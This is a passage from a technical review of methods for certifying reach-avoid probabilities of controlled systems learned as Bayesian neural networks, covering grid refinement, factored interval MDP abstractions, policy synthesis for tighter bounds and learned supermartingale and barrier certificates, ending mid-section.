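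It is hard to say how much adaptive refinement saves, because the experiments in these papers don't include cell counts from before and after refinement. The verification runs in *StocHy* use uniform grids, although the tool has an adaptive option, but they do show the benefit of a finer grid. In one test, the carbon dioxide level and temperature of a room had to stay within limits for three steps of 15 minutes.

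| Cells | Largest gap between bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 576 | 0.236 | 87 s |
| 1,089 | 0.174 | 388 s |
| 2,304 | 0.121 | 1,553 s |
| 4,225 | 0.089 | 4,855 s |

The gap times the number of pieces per axis is between 5.6 and 5.9 in every row, so the gap shrinks in proportion to the cell width. Halving the gap on a uniform grid therefore takes $2^n$ times as many cells. The time grows roughly with the square of the cell count when a method computes transition probabilities between all pairs of cells. With a tenth of the cells, such a method would run about a hundred times faster. The BNN recursion does not compute all these pairwise probabilities, so it would run only about ten times faster.

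In *Efficiency through Uncertainty*, Cauchi and colleagues used a non-uniform grid of 3,612 cells for their two-mode example. They started with cells 0.13 wide and refined those in the goal and the obstacle to a width of 0.05. Estimated by area, a uniform grid of the finest cells would have about 12,800, so the non-uniform grid reduced the cell count roughly 3.5-fold. The rule chooses which cells to refine by location rather than by measured error. It also places fine cells in the interior of the goal and the obstacle, where the reach-avoid probability is already known.

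*Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (Zhang and Soudjani, 2025) estimates from data how fast the transition probabilities can change and sets the cell size accordingly. The estimates converge at a rate of $n_d^{-1/(3+n)}$ for $n_d$ data points and $n$ state variables. Halving the estimation error therefore takes $2^{3+n}$ times as much data, or 32 times for two variables and 128 times for four. So for systems learned in this way, a finer grid is only useful with far more data.

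Gracia and Lahijanian tighten the bound without splitting the partition further. An ordinary IMDP limits the probability of reaching each cell separately. If a noise piece with probability 0.2 always leads to one of two cells but could miss either, the lower limit for each is zero, and the worst case may assign no probability to either. Their model assigns the 0.2 to the pair as a group, and the worst case puts it in the worse cell. They prove that this is at least as tight as the interval model on the same partition. The BNN recursion does the same with weight boxes if it uses the smallest value among the cells each box can lead to, so an ordinary IMDP built from the same boxes would not tighten the bound for the probability already accounted for.

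Neither paper on BNN dynamics reports splitting cells. Wicker and colleagues note that their method allows any partition, but give fixed cell widths for the puck. Their thresholds can adapt to each cell, but this does not change the cells themselves.

### A boundary in two dimensions

Let the state be a point $(x, y)$ in the unit square. Suppose every network in the posterior moves states with $x + y > 1$ into the goal in one step and all others into an obstacle, with negligible noise. Both bounds are then 1 on cells above the line $x + y = 1$ and 0 on cells below it, where a cell that touches the line only at a corner counts as lying on one side. On cells that the line crosses, the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 1, so the loop splits only those cells.

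A $4 \times 4$ grid has 16 cells, and the line crosses four of them. Splitting each of those four into four gives $16 - 4 + 16 = 28$ cells. The line crosses eight of the new cells, and splitting those the same way gives $28 - 8 + 32 = 52$ cells.

| Finest cell width | Cells on the line | Refined grid | Uniform grid | Average lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 0.375 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 28 | 64 | 0.438 |
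| 1/16 | 16 | 52 | 256 | 0.469 |
| 1/32 | 32 | 100 | 1,024 | 0.484 |
| 1/64 | 64 | 196 | 4,096 | 0.492 |

Both grids give the same average bound, and the true average is 0.5. Each round of refinement doubles the number of cells on the line but quadruples the number of cells in a uniform grid.

### The same boundary in more dimensions

Cutting all but one of the $n$ state axes into $m$ pieces divides the space into $m^{n-1}$ columns along the remaining axis. If the boundary crosses every column, each column contains at least one cell that needs splitting, so the finest level has at least $m^{n-1}$ such cells. The neighbouring cells created during refinement roughly double the total. The refinement in the table starts from four pieces per axis and stops at a cell width of 1/32.

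| State variables | Uniform grid | Refined grid, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | 100 |
| 4 | about 1 million | about 70,000 |
| 6 | about 1.1 billion | about 68 million |
| 8 | about 1.1 trillion | about 69 billion |

Refinement reduces the cell count about 15-fold for four variables and never more than 16-fold, which is half the number of pieces per axis. The count still grows exponentially, by a factor of about 32 with each additional variable, so refinement offsets a little less than the growth from one variable.

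For the puck's grid, with 35 pieces along each position axis, the same reasoning gives a saving of at most about 17-fold. With that maximum saving, the estimated time would fall from 44 days to two or three days for three spatial axes, and from 21 years to a little over one year for four.

Adaptive refinement would save less if the value function changed gradually. Noise and weight uncertainty blur the boundary into a band, and once the cells are narrower than the band, all the cells inside it need further splitting. If the band fills a fifth of the state space, refinement saves at most a factor of about five, and the number of cells again grows as $m^n$.

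The saving can also be much larger. If the boundary depends on only $d$ of the $n$ variables, splitting along those axes alone needs about $m^{d-1}$ cells. But the boundary usually comes to depend on the other variables as the recursion moves back from the end of the horizon. For example, the goal may depend only on position at the last step, while a few steps earlier, whether a puck can still avoid a wall also depends on its speed.

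### Choosing actions for the bound

A policy learned from rewards may steer close to an obstacle because that is the shortest route. The successor boxes then touch unsafe cells, and the bound drops sharply even if the puck would almost always get past. A finer grid would shrink the boxes. Alternatively, the policy could steer so that the boxes on the existing grid stay clear of unsafe cells.

Dynamic programming finds such actions during the backward recursion. At each cell and time step it tries every action $u$ and keeps the best:

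$$K^*_k(q) = \max_u \; \eta^n \sum_j P(\hat H_j) \min_{q' \in Q_j(u)} K^*_{k+1}(q').$$

The set $Q_j(u)$ contains the cells that the successor box touches under action $u$. The result is a look-up table with one action for each cell and time step, together with its certificate. Choosing each action separately gives the best bound possible for the given grid, actions and weight boxes, because a higher $K^*_{k+1}$ never lowers $K^*_k$. In the version by Wicker and colleagues, which uses probability bands, a higher $K^*_{k+1}$ can lower $K^*_k$. If the value of one cell rises into a higher band, a successor box that also touches a neighbour still in the lower band fits in neither band and no longer contributes to the bound.

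The action with the best bound may not be the safest. Suppose one action leads to cells with a value of 0.9 for 70% of the posterior, while for the other 30% a corner of the successor box touches an obstacle. Ignoring noise, its bound is 0.63, although its true success rate might be 0.95. Another action leads to cells with a value of 0.85 for the whole posterior, and its true success rate is 0.87. Dynamic programming picks the second action, which raises the guarantee from 0.63 to 0.85 but lowers the actual probability of success from 0.95 to 0.87.

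### Training a neural policy

Trying every action is feasible for the puck's two forces but not for many controls. Wicker and colleagues therefore also train neural policies, one for each time step, working backwards and starting each from the weights of the one just trained. With a threshold $p_t$, let $A_k$ be the set of states where $K_{k+1} \ge p_t$ and $R_k$ the set where $K_{k+1} \le 1 - p_t$. The training then minimises

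$$\alpha \, d(\bar y, A_k) - (1 - \alpha)\, d(\bar y, R_k),$$

where $\bar y$ is the next state predicted by networks drawn from the posterior and $d$ is the distance from a point to a set. With their choice of $\alpha = 0.25$, staying away from bad states counts three times as much as approaching good ones. (The published formula has the opposite signs, which would suit maximisation, and adds up the networks' predictions where an average seems to be meant.) To make the policy work for a whole neighbourhood of states, they train on the worst loss within a small distance of each state, using interval propagation to bound it.

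This loss can guide training even in cells whose bound is zero. Like *BNN-DP*, it has the weakness that an average prediction can look safe when the individual predictions are not. The proof does not depend on the loss, because the usual recursion certifies the policy after training. A poor loss can therefore lead to a low bound but not an invalid one.

Wicker and colleagues do this more directly in their 2021 paper. They add the lower bound itself to the reward and improve the policy by gradient ascent, much as others train image classifiers to be easier to verify. Gradient ascent improves an existing policy but is not guaranteed to find the best one.

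### How far the bounds rose

In the journal version, Wicker and colleagues used the same BNN to compare the policy learned from rewards with the one found by dynamic programming over 100 actions. They measured success as the share of 500 simulated runs that met the specification.

| Course | Success, learned policy | Success, policy chosen for the bound | Average bound, learned policy | Average bound, policy chosen for the bound |
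|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.789 | 0.94 | 0.212 | 0.789 |
| V2 | 0.805 | 0.94 | 0.192 | 0.597 |
| Zigzag | 0.815 | 1.00 | 0.189 | 0.710 |

The average bound rose by a factor of 3.1 to 3.8, which does not match the factor of eight to nine in the paper's introduction. On V1 and V2, most of the gain came from higher bounds among covered states (those with a bound above zero). On Zigzag, the average bound among covered states fell, so the gain came entirely from coverage, the share of states that are covered, which rose almost fivefold.

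The simulated success rate rose too. Wicker and colleagues explain that the original reward only penalised closeness to an obstacle, so a short cut could be worth the penalty, whereas the recursion counts any collision as failure. The simulated success rate is only loosely comparable with the average bound, because the runs and the averages may cover different starting states. The paper also describes the plotted runs both as tests of the learned model and as tests of the real physics, so it is unclear which they are.

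The gain may be overstated, because the software may have used the formula with the wrong band edge described in the previous section. If so, the bounds after the change would be too high, but those before it would not. Certifying the final policies again with the ordinary algorithm would settle this.

In the 2021 experiments, training for the bound also narrowed the gap between certified averages and simulated success, for starting states near the goal.

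| System | Simulated, before | Certified, before | Simulated, after | Certified, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck, open plane | 0.738 | 0.444 | 0.986 | 0.960 |
| Car, Zigzag | 1.00 | 0.786 | 1.00 | 0.855 |
| Hovercraft, open space | 1.00 | 0.668 | 1.00 | 0.971 |

For the puck and the hovercraft, the difference between simulated and certified success shrank from about 0.3 to 0.03. For the car it shrank much less, from 0.21 to 0.145. The car was the only one of the three that had to pass obstacles, which may have left little room for a route that kept its successor boxes clear.

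On V1, choosing actions for the bound raised the average to 0.762 with VI and 0.789 with HMC, eliminating the large lead that VI had with the learned policy. This is probably because the new policy can avoid regions where the HMC posterior is uncertain. Wicker and colleagues also found that training the VI model for more epochs led to better guarantees, as one would expect from a more accurate model.

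### What a better policy does for scale

Changing the policy leaves the number of cells at $m^n$ and adds a search over actions, but the same grid then certifies a higher probability of success. For the 2021 puck, the gap between simulated and certified success fell by a factor of 11. If the gap shrinks in proportion to the cell width, as in the *StocHy* test, and comes entirely from the cells, a uniform grid would need $11^4$, or about 15,000, times as many cells for the same reduction.

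It may therefore be possible to certify a system with one or two more variables on a coarser grid, by accepting a policy that stays farther from obstacles. Wicker and colleagues changed the policy on a fixed grid and did not test how coarse the grid could become before the bound fell back to its old level.

In some cells the bound stays at zero under every policy. For example, a puck that is too fast and too close to a wall will hit it whatever action is taken. The bound is also zero where cells are so wide that no action moves the successor box out of the starting cell, and there only splitting the cells can raise it.

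A search over actions can also exploit errors in the model. It favors actions whose outcomes are certain under the posterior, even where the posterior is wrong. The certified probability of the chosen policy is therefore more likely to be too high for the real system than that of a policy learned without regard to the bound. New data collected under the chosen policy would show such errors, but updating the posterior requires recomputing the certificate.

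The two remedies work well together in principle. One can choose actions on a coarse grid, split the cells where the bound remains low, and keep the old action in each piece unless another action has a higher bound. Entries at earlier time steps stay valid when an action is replaced, because the bounds they rely on have only gone up. The search then tries many actions only in the cells that are still hard to certify.

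## Storing transition probabilities coordinate by coordinate

The BNN recursion passes its sampled networks over every cell again at each time step. An IMDP avoids this repetition. One computes its lower and upper transition limits for each pair of cells once per action, and reuses them for every step of the horizon and for new goals on the same grid. The cost is memory. A grid with $m$ pieces on each of $n$ axes has $m^n$ cells, so an ordinary ("flat") IMDP takes up to

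$$2\,m^{2n}$$

numbers per action. With $m = 20$ and $n = 4$ there are 160,000 cells and 25.6 billion pairs of cells. At eight bytes per number, the limits take about 410 gigabytes for a single action.

### One table per axis

Suppose the coordinates of the next state are independent once the current state $x$ and action $u$ are fixed. The probability of landing in a cell is then a product with one factor per axis,

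$$T(q' \mid x, u) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} T_i(q'_i \mid x, u),$$

where $q'_i$ is the piece of axis $i$ that the cell $q'$ occupies. Only the randomness has to be independent, so the next position may still depend on the current velocity. Any function with additive Gaussian noise that is independent across coordinates meets the condition.

One can therefore store the factors instead of the products. This takes $n$ tables, each with a row for every current cell and a column for every piece of one axis, or $2n\,m^{n+1}$ numbers per action. Storage falls by a factor of $m^{n-1}/n$. In the example, the tables hold 25.6 million numbers per action, about 205 megabytes, which is 2,000 times less than the products need.

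There are still $m^n$ cells, and each needs its own bound at every time step. For a drone with twelve state variables and ten pieces per axis, the coordinate tables alone would take about two petabytes per action.

In *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024) developed this model for continuous systems with known or learned dynamics. Other papers call it a factored IMDP.

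### Value iteration on the tables

On a flat IMDP, value iteration finds the worst case by giving each successor cell its minimum probability, then assigning the remaining probability to the lowest-value cells first, up to their maximum probabilities.

Mathiesen and colleagues apply the same procedure to one coordinate at a time. With four coordinates, they fix the next values of the first three and find the worst average over the $m$ pieces of the fourth axis. Repeating this for every combination of the first three turns a table of $m^4$ values into one of $m^3$. They then remove the third, second and first coordinates in the same way, which leaves a single number, the bound for that cell and action. For $m = 20$, this means solving $8{,}000 + 400 + 20 + 1 = 8{,}421$ small problems with 20 entries each.

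The running time therefore shrinks much less than the memory. If every cell can lead to every other, the work per time step still grows with the square of the number of cells, as it does for a flat IMDP, and only a logarithmic factor gets smaller.

The tables also give tighter bounds than a flat IMDP built by multiplying their limits. For example, suppose a system has two coordinates, each of which lands in the lower half of its axis with probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Let $K_{k+1}$ be 1 in the two cells where the coordinates are both low or both high, and 0 in the other two.

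| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Flat IMDP with multiplied limits | 0.32 |
| One coordinate at a time | 0.40 |
| Exact worst case over independent coordinates | 0.48 |

After multiplication, each of the four cells has a probability between 0.16 and 0.36. The flat model can then put 0.68 on the mixed cells, which no pair of independent coordinates can do within their intervals. The coordinate-by-coordinate method rules this out, but it still lets the worst case for the second coordinate depend on the value of the first. This dependence can only lower the result, so the bound stays valid. Mathiesen and colleagues prove that this bound is never below the flat model's bound on the same grid.

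Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, close the remaining gap for systems with finitely many states. They prove that the exact worst case always occurs where every coordinate's distribution is a corner of its set of allowed distributions. The example has only four such combinations to check, but in general their number can grow exponentially. The paper therefore also replaces each product $h = pq$ with four linear inequalities, known as a McCormick envelope, and solves a linear program. This program also returns 0.48 in the example, but it needs a variable for each combination of next values, so on a grid it would have up to $m^n$ variables for every cell and action.

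### The largest systems with known models

Mathiesen and colleagues compared their method with the flat IMDPs of Steven Adams and colleagues (2022) over ten time steps. The table shows the larger benchmarks, with the lower bound averaged over cells.

| System | State variables | Cells | Flat: average bound | Coordinate tables: average bound | Flat: memory | Coordinate tables: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
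| Car learned with deep kernels | 3 | 25,600 | 0.216 | 0.362 | 14.3 GB | 0.35 GB |
| Building temperature control | 4 | 1,225 | 0.090 | 0.263 | 105 MB | 3 MB |
| Cart-pole, neural network model | 4 | 192,000 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 1.6 GB | 0.6 GB |
| Linear system | 6 | 262,144 | out of memory | 0.958 | about 1.1 TB | 0.24 GB |
| Linear system | 7 | 2,097,152 | no result in 24 hours | 0.952 | about 70 TB | 2.3 GB |

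The largest system has seven variables and eight pieces per axis. It has no control inputs or obstacles, and its only task is to stay inside a box. Ten steps of value iteration took 3.9 hours on 12 processor cores, compared with six minutes for the six-variable system.

The reported lower bound of 0.952 cannot be valid for the stated noise. Mathiesen and colleagues write the noise as Gaussian with variance 0.1 (standard deviation 0.32), in a box extending 1 either side of zero. A rough calculation gives at most a 0.4 chance of staying inside for ten steps, even from the centre. The bound would be plausible if 0.1 were the standard deviation. The memory figures do not depend on this.

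The cart-pole model is closest to a BNN, because its dynamics are an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The coordinate tables took four minutes to build, compared with almost 12 hours for the flat model. But value iteration took over nine minutes instead of four seconds, and the average lower bound of 0.004 is too low to be useful. The average gap between the upper and lower bounds was 0.76, probably because the cells were too coarse, with each velocity piece 3.4 units wide.

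Finer cells near obstacles would help, but the published method needs a complete rectangular grid. Mathiesen and colleagues turned off the earlier deep-kernel study's refinement because it leaves cells that do not line up.

They also tested a horizon of 100 steps on a two-variable parking task, against SySCoRe, a tool that builds ordinary Markov decision processes. The coordinate tables used 2,500 cells and 36 megabytes, and the average gap between the bounds was 0.020. SySCoRe's gap was 0.029 with 90,000 cells, but it used only 29 megabytes because it stores much less per cell. For the same memory, the two methods perform similarly in two dimensions. SySCoRe can only grid two-dimensional systems, so the experiment does not show which is better in four or more dimensions.

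### Tables learned from data

In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Mahdi Nazeri, Frederik Baymler Mathiesen and colleagues build the tables from recorded transitions without fitting a model. They assume that the noise is independent across coordinates and that they have a limit on how fast each coordinate of the next state can change with the current state and action (a Lipschitz constant). For each cell and action:

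1. Collect the recorded transitions that start in the cell.
2. Widen each recorded next state into a box that covers every start in the cell under the same noise, using the Lipschitz constants.
3. Project the box onto each axis, and count how often it lies wholly inside a piece and how often it touches one.
4. Turn the counts into lower and upper probability limits with an exact binomial confidence interval.

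All limits hold at once with 95% confidence. Unlike a BNN certificate, the resulting guarantee covers the real system.

| System | State variables | Memory saving over flat IMDP | Flat, 1,000 samples | Factored, 1,000 samples | Flat, 25,000 samples | Factored, 25,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 2.9× | 0.901 | 0.918 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 4.6× | 0.350 | 0.494 | 0.893 | 0.908 |
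| Mountain car | 2 | 2.6× | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.888 | 0.902 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 15.4× | 0.001 | 0.268 | 0.861 | 0.922 |
| Planar robot | 4 | 23.6× | out of memory | 0.502 | out of memory | 0.868 |

The sample counts are per cell and action, and the other figures are certified probabilities from one starting state. The largest gain is about 27 percentage points (up to 25 in the abstract), for the unicycle with few samples. With 25,000 samples, the gains shrink to six points or less.

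By the formula, the planar robot's tables should take 6,750 times less memory than a flat IMDP, but the measured saving is only about 24-fold. The formula for flat storage gives a worst case that well-written code rarely reaches. Both programs skip transitions they don't need to store, and from most cells the robot can reach only a small part of the grid in one step.

Storing probabilities by coordinate tightens the bounds for two reasons. First, a box counts toward a lower limit if it fits inside a piece along one axis, whereas the flat method requires it to fit along all axes together. Second, there are fewer limits to estimate, so each can use a larger share of the allowed 5% error. For the planar robot, having fewer limits reduces the samples needed for a given precision by only about 27%, so the easier fit test probably matters more.

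The amount of data needed still grows with the number of cells. The planar robot has 810,000 cells and nine actions, so taking 25,000 samples for each cell-action pair requires 182 billion transitions. A simulator can produce that many, but a single real robot taking one step per second would need about 5,800 years.

### Compressing the value table too

The table $K_k$ still has $m^n$ entries. Writing it as a sum of $r$ terms, each a product of $n$ functions of one coordinate, takes $r\,n\,m$ numbers. For $r = 10$, $n = 4$ and $m = 20$, that is 800 numbers instead of 160,000. *Unraveling tensor structures in correct-by-design controller synthesis* (2025) presents a value iteration that uses such low-rank structure, and *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (2025) uses tensor-structured value functions for systems of several agents.

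The memory saved depends on the shape of the value function. An exact representation of the diagonal boundary $x + y = 1$ from the previous section needs about as many terms as there are pieces per axis, so it saves nothing. Dropping terms saves memory, but the certificate then requires a proof that the compressed table never exceeds the exact one.

### Why shared weights break the product

For a fixed weight vector $w$, the BNN's next state is $f^w(x, u)$ plus independent noise, so the product form holds. But the model draws $w$ at random, and all output coordinates use the same draw. The transition probability is then an average of products,

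$$T(q' \mid x, u) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{n} T^w_i(q'_i \mid x, u)\; p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw,$$

which generally differs from the product of the averages. The next state has covariance

$$\sigma^2 I + \mathrm{Cov}_w\big[f^w(x, u)\big],$$

and the second term links the coordinates whenever the networks' errors in them tend to occur together.

Ignoring the dependence between coordinates can make the bound invalid. Suppose the posterior consists of two equally likely networks. From a certain cell, one network moves both coordinates to the lower half of their axes, and the other moves both to the upper half. Each coordinate lands in its lower half with probability 0.5, so the product model assigns probability 0.25 to each of the four combinations of halves. If $K_{k+1}$ is 1 where one coordinate is low and the other is high, and 0 elsewhere, the true average is 0, but the product model gives 0.5.

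Nazeri and colleagues prove that a product-form model can never contain such a distribution, however wide the limits for each coordinate. Both they and Mathiesen and colleagues leave dependent coordinates to future work. None of the papers discussed here applies coordinate tables to a BNN, so the workarounds below are partly or wholly inferences.

### Keeping the networks apart

Mathiesen and colleagues propose a method for models that pick one of several Gaussian distributions at random. They build separate tables for each Gaussian, run the coordinate-by-coordinate calculation on each, and average the results using the worst weights the model allows. On a system with two state variables that switches between two linear models, the average bound was 0.411, against 0.366 for a flat IMDP, and memory fell from 41 to 4.5 megabytes.

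A posterior made of $M$ sampled networks has the same form, with fixed weights of $1/M$:

$$K_k(q) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} W_j(q).$$

Here $W_j(q)$ is the result for network $j$ under the given policy. This would be a valid bound for the sampled model and would also remove the factor $\eta^n$, because the tables include the whole noise distribution.

The difficulty is that the mixture has 500 networks instead of two. On the puck's grid of $35 \times 35 \times 5 \times 5$ cells, a fixed policy needs 160 numbers per cell for one network and 80,000 for 500 networks. A flat IMDP for the averaged model needs 61,250 per cell, so the mixture would take more memory (20 gigabytes against 15). With a third spatial axis, the mixture would take about 5 terabytes and the flat IMDP about 460 terabytes.

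Storing only the range of each network's output for each cell saves memory. This takes $2n$ numbers, and the Gaussian probabilities can be computed when they are needed. The total is about 1 GB for the puck and 260 GB for three spatial axes.

Gracia and Lahijanian's model that assigns each piece of the noise to a group of cells supports coordinate-by-coordinate storage without requiring independent coordinates. It is also at least as tight as their second model, which puts probability limits on groups of cells and needs linear programming. For a BNN, each pair of a sampled network and a noise piece could take the place of a noise piece, but nobody appears to have built this.

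### One set of limits for all networks

One could also widen the limits for each coordinate until they hold for every network in the posterior. The result is a valid lower bound even though no product distribution matches the averaged model, because it is no higher than the average of $K_{k+1}$ under any single network, and therefore no higher than the average over the whole posterior. This argument does not appear in the papers above.

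The bound is usually poor because it can't exceed the worst network's bound. With 500 sampled networks, a single network whose dynamics lead into an obstacle lowers the mixture's probability by only 0.2% per step, but it can bring the shared bound to zero. In the example with two networks, the widened limits run from 0 to 1 and the bound is 0 for either table.

Grouping similar networks saves memory and time but loses some precision. With 20 groups of 25 networks, each group gets limits that cover all its members, and the calculation averages the 20 results. This takes 1/25 of the memory and time that separate tables for each network would need. The loss of precision depends on how much the networks within a group disagree, and the best grouping may differ from cell to cell.

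### Changing the model

If each output coordinate has its own network, with no shared weights, the independence assumption holds exactly. The exact posterior also splits into one part per coordinate if the priors and the noise are independent across coordinates. One can then average over the weights separately for each coordinate, so the tables are no larger than for a single network. With 500 sampled networks per coordinate, the four tables for the puck would represent all $500^4$, or 62.5 billion, combinations of sampled networks.

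Separate networks can also take fewer inputs. The puck's next position along one axis depends only on its position and velocity along that axis, so the table for that coordinate needs $m^2$ rows instead of $m^4$. Nazeri and colleagues leave exploiting this sparsity to later work.

A less drastic change keeps one shared network and makes only the last layer Bayesian, where each output has its own row of weights. If the posterior treats the rows as independent Gaussians, the next state is exactly Gaussian with independent coordinates, and the method of Mathiesen and colleagues applies directly. Their deep-kernel car model is the closest tested case, since it combines a neural network with a Gaussian process and also treats the coordinates as independent. It has only three state variables, and its average certified probability was 0.362.

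Both changes discard some of the uncertainty that the original BNN represents. A last-layer posterior leaves out uncertainty about the hidden layers, and separate networks treat errors in different coordinates as unrelated. If the data leave a robot's mass uncertain, for example, errors in its predicted acceleration are related across axes, because a heavier robot accelerates less along all of them. Separate networks would not represent this relationship, so their certified probability could be higher or lower than the shared network's, depending on where the obstacles are.

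## Learned functions that bound the value function

A cell table stores a number for every cell at every time step. A neural network with a few thousand weights could replace it, because the proof that $K_k$ is a lower bound relies on an inequality that links each time step to the next, not on cells.

### The Bellman inequality

Let $W_0, \dots, W_N$ be any bounded functions of the state that satisfy

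$$W_N(x) \le \mathbf{1}_G(x), \qquad W_k(x) \le \mathbf{1}_G(x) + \mathbf{1}_S(x)\,\mathbb{E}\big[W_{k+1}(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k = x\big].$$

Then $W_k(x) \le V_k(x)$ for every state and every step. The proof is by backward induction. At the last step, $V_N = \mathbf{1}_G$ and the claim is immediate. If $W_{k+1} \le V_{k+1}$ everywhere, the average of $W_{k+1}$ over the next state is at most the average of $V_{k+1}$, and substituting the larger average into the right-hand side gives $V_k(x)$. The cell table is the special case in which each $W_k$ is constant on every cell.

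A trained network will usually break the inequality slightly in places. Suppose $W_k$ exceeds the right-hand side by at most $\delta_k$ at any state. The same induction gives

$$W_k(x) \le V_k(x) + \delta_k + \delta_{k+1} + \dots + \delta_N,$$

because an error in $W_{k+1}$ passes through the average without growing, and step $k$ then adds its own. Subtracting the sum from $W_0$ gives a valid bound. To lose at most 0.05 over 50 steps, the violation must stay below 0.001 per step. (The last condition need not cost anything, since $W_N$ only has to stay below the goal's indicator function.)

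If the violation varies from state to state, it loosens the bound by its expected sum along a run, as with the gap of a cell table. For example, if one run in a thousand enters a corner where the violation is 0.2, and stays for a single step, the corner loosens the bound by only 0.0002. Using this requires a proven limit on how often runs enter the corner.

### Training and its blind spots

The functions can be trained backward in time. For each $k$, the training procedure samples many states, simulates several next states from each, and averages $W_{k+1}$ over each state's simulated next states. The loss penalises $W_k$ wherever it exceeds the right-hand side. A second term rewards large values of $W_k$, because the zero function would otherwise minimise the loss.

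A low loss does not prove that the inequality holds at every state, because the loss is an average over sampled states. A million samples correspond to about 32 points per axis in four dimensions, but only about three per axis in twelve dimensions. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) trains its networks with penalties of this kind and notes that the result is not necessarily a valid certificate. It therefore monitors how the learned function changes while the system runs. A guarantee before the system runs requires a separate check that covers every state.

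Training affects how good the candidate is, but its validity depends only on the check. Similarly, with the weight boxes, random draws affected only the tightness of the bound.

### Reach-avoid supermartingales

With no time limit, a single function can replace the whole sequence. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees*, define a reach-avoid supermartingale for a target probability $p < 1$. It is a continuous function $M$ of the state with four properties:

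1. $M(x) \ge 0$ everywhere.
2. $M(x) \le 1$ at every starting state.
3. $M(x) \ge 1/(1-p)$ at every unsafe state.
4. At every state outside the goal where $M(x) \le 1/(1-p)$, the expected value of $M$ after one step is at most $M(x) - \epsilon$, for some fixed $\epsilon > 0$.

Here $M$ measures danger, so lower values are better. Such a function guarantees success with probability at least $p$. In each run, $M$ falls on average until the run enters the goal or $M$ reaches $1/(1-p)$. A nonnegative quantity that starts at 1 or less and never rises on average reaches a level $\lambda$ with probability at most $1/\lambda$. So $M$ reaches $1/(1-p)$ before the run enters the goal with probability at most $1-p$, and no run can become unsafe without $M$ reaching this level.

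The run must also reach the goal. Since $M$ decreases by at least $\epsilon$ per step on average and cannot become negative, the expected number of steps before stopping is at most $1/\epsilon$. The run therefore stops eventually with probability 1, and it stops in the goal with probability at least $p$. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes both parts of the argument in general terms, using a maximal inequality for safety and a convergence theorem for reaching the goal.

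For example, a robot moves among positions 0 to 3, starting at 1, with the goal at 0 and an unsafe state at 3. Each step moves it one place toward the goal with probability 0.9 and one place away with probability 0.1. The function $M(x) = 8^{x-1}$ has the values 0.125, 1, 8 and 64 at positions 0 to 3. The average next value is $0.9 \times 0.125 + 0.1 \times 8 = 0.9125$ from position 1 and $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 64 = 7.3$ from position 2. All four conditions hold with $\epsilon = 0.0875$ and $1/(1-p) = 64$, so the certified reach-avoid probability is $p = 0.984$, compared with an exact probability of 0.989.

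The guaranteed probability is lower over a finite horizon. The chance that a run is still going after $N$ steps is at most $1/(\epsilon N)$, so the probability of success within $N$ steps is at least $p - 1/(\epsilon N)$. In the example, this gives a lower bound of only 0.756 for 50 steps. But $M$ here shrinks by a constant factor of 0.9125 per step, so the chance of still running is at most $0.9125^{50} \approx 0.01$, which raises the lower bound to 0.974. Training $M$ to shrink by a constant factor would therefore help with BNN specifications that have a time limit.

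Žikelić and colleagues find $M$ with a loop between a learner and a verifier:

1. Train a starting policy by reinforcement learning.
2. Train a network for $M$, adjusting the policy too, with penalties for breaking the conditions at sampled states.
3. Check the conditions over the whole state space.
4. If the check fails, add the failing states to the training data, use a finer check and return to step 2.

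Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 units, and each run had a three-hour limit. The highest certified probabilities were 93.3% for a linear system, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for a task with two obstacles. All three systems have two state variables.

A further test started from poorly trained policies. With the policy fixed, the loop found no certificate for any of the three systems. When it could also adjust the policy, it certified probabilities of 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the obstacle task, but still failed on the pendulum. As with policies chosen for the cell bound, much of the success came from changing the policy to make it easier to certify.

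### Barrier functions and their linear loss

For the simpler task of staying safe, the usual certificate is a stochastic barrier function. This is a nonnegative function $B$ that is at most $b$ at the starting states and at least 1 at the unsafe ones, and whose expected value rises by at most $c$ per step in the safe set. The probability of becoming unsafe within $N$ steps is then at most

$$b + cN.$$

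The same proof applies to $B(x_k) + c(N-k)$, which does not increase in expectation, starts at no more than $b + cN$, and is at least 1 whenever the system is unsafe.

The loss in certified probability grows in proportion to the horizon. With $c = 0.001$, it is 0.05 over 50 steps and 1 over 1,000 steps, which leaves no guarantee. Setting $c = 0$ does not help under Gaussian noise, which eventually pushes any system out of a bounded region.

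*Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz et al., 2022) computes barrier functions for noisy neural network models of dynamics by convex optimisation. If the safety probability is too low, a linear program chooses control inputs that raise it while interfering as little as possible. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) uses a neural network as the barrier. It checks the barrier conditions with bound propagation and linear programming, and uses the same bounds during training.

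*LUCID* (2025) certified safety probabilities between 54% and 63% for a black-box system with two state variables, in three to five minutes. The best run had $b = 0.18$ and $c = 0.04$, and its figures are consistent with a horizon of about five steps. By the formula, the linear term would reduce the probability certified by the same barrier to zero after about 20 steps.

### One polynomial per time step

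A separate function for each step can follow the value function as it changes, which a single function cannot do. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, do this with polynomials. With $i$ steps to go, a nonnegative polynomial $R_i$ must be at most $1 + \alpha_i$ on the goal and at most $\alpha_i$ on unsafe states. On the remaining safe states it must satisfy

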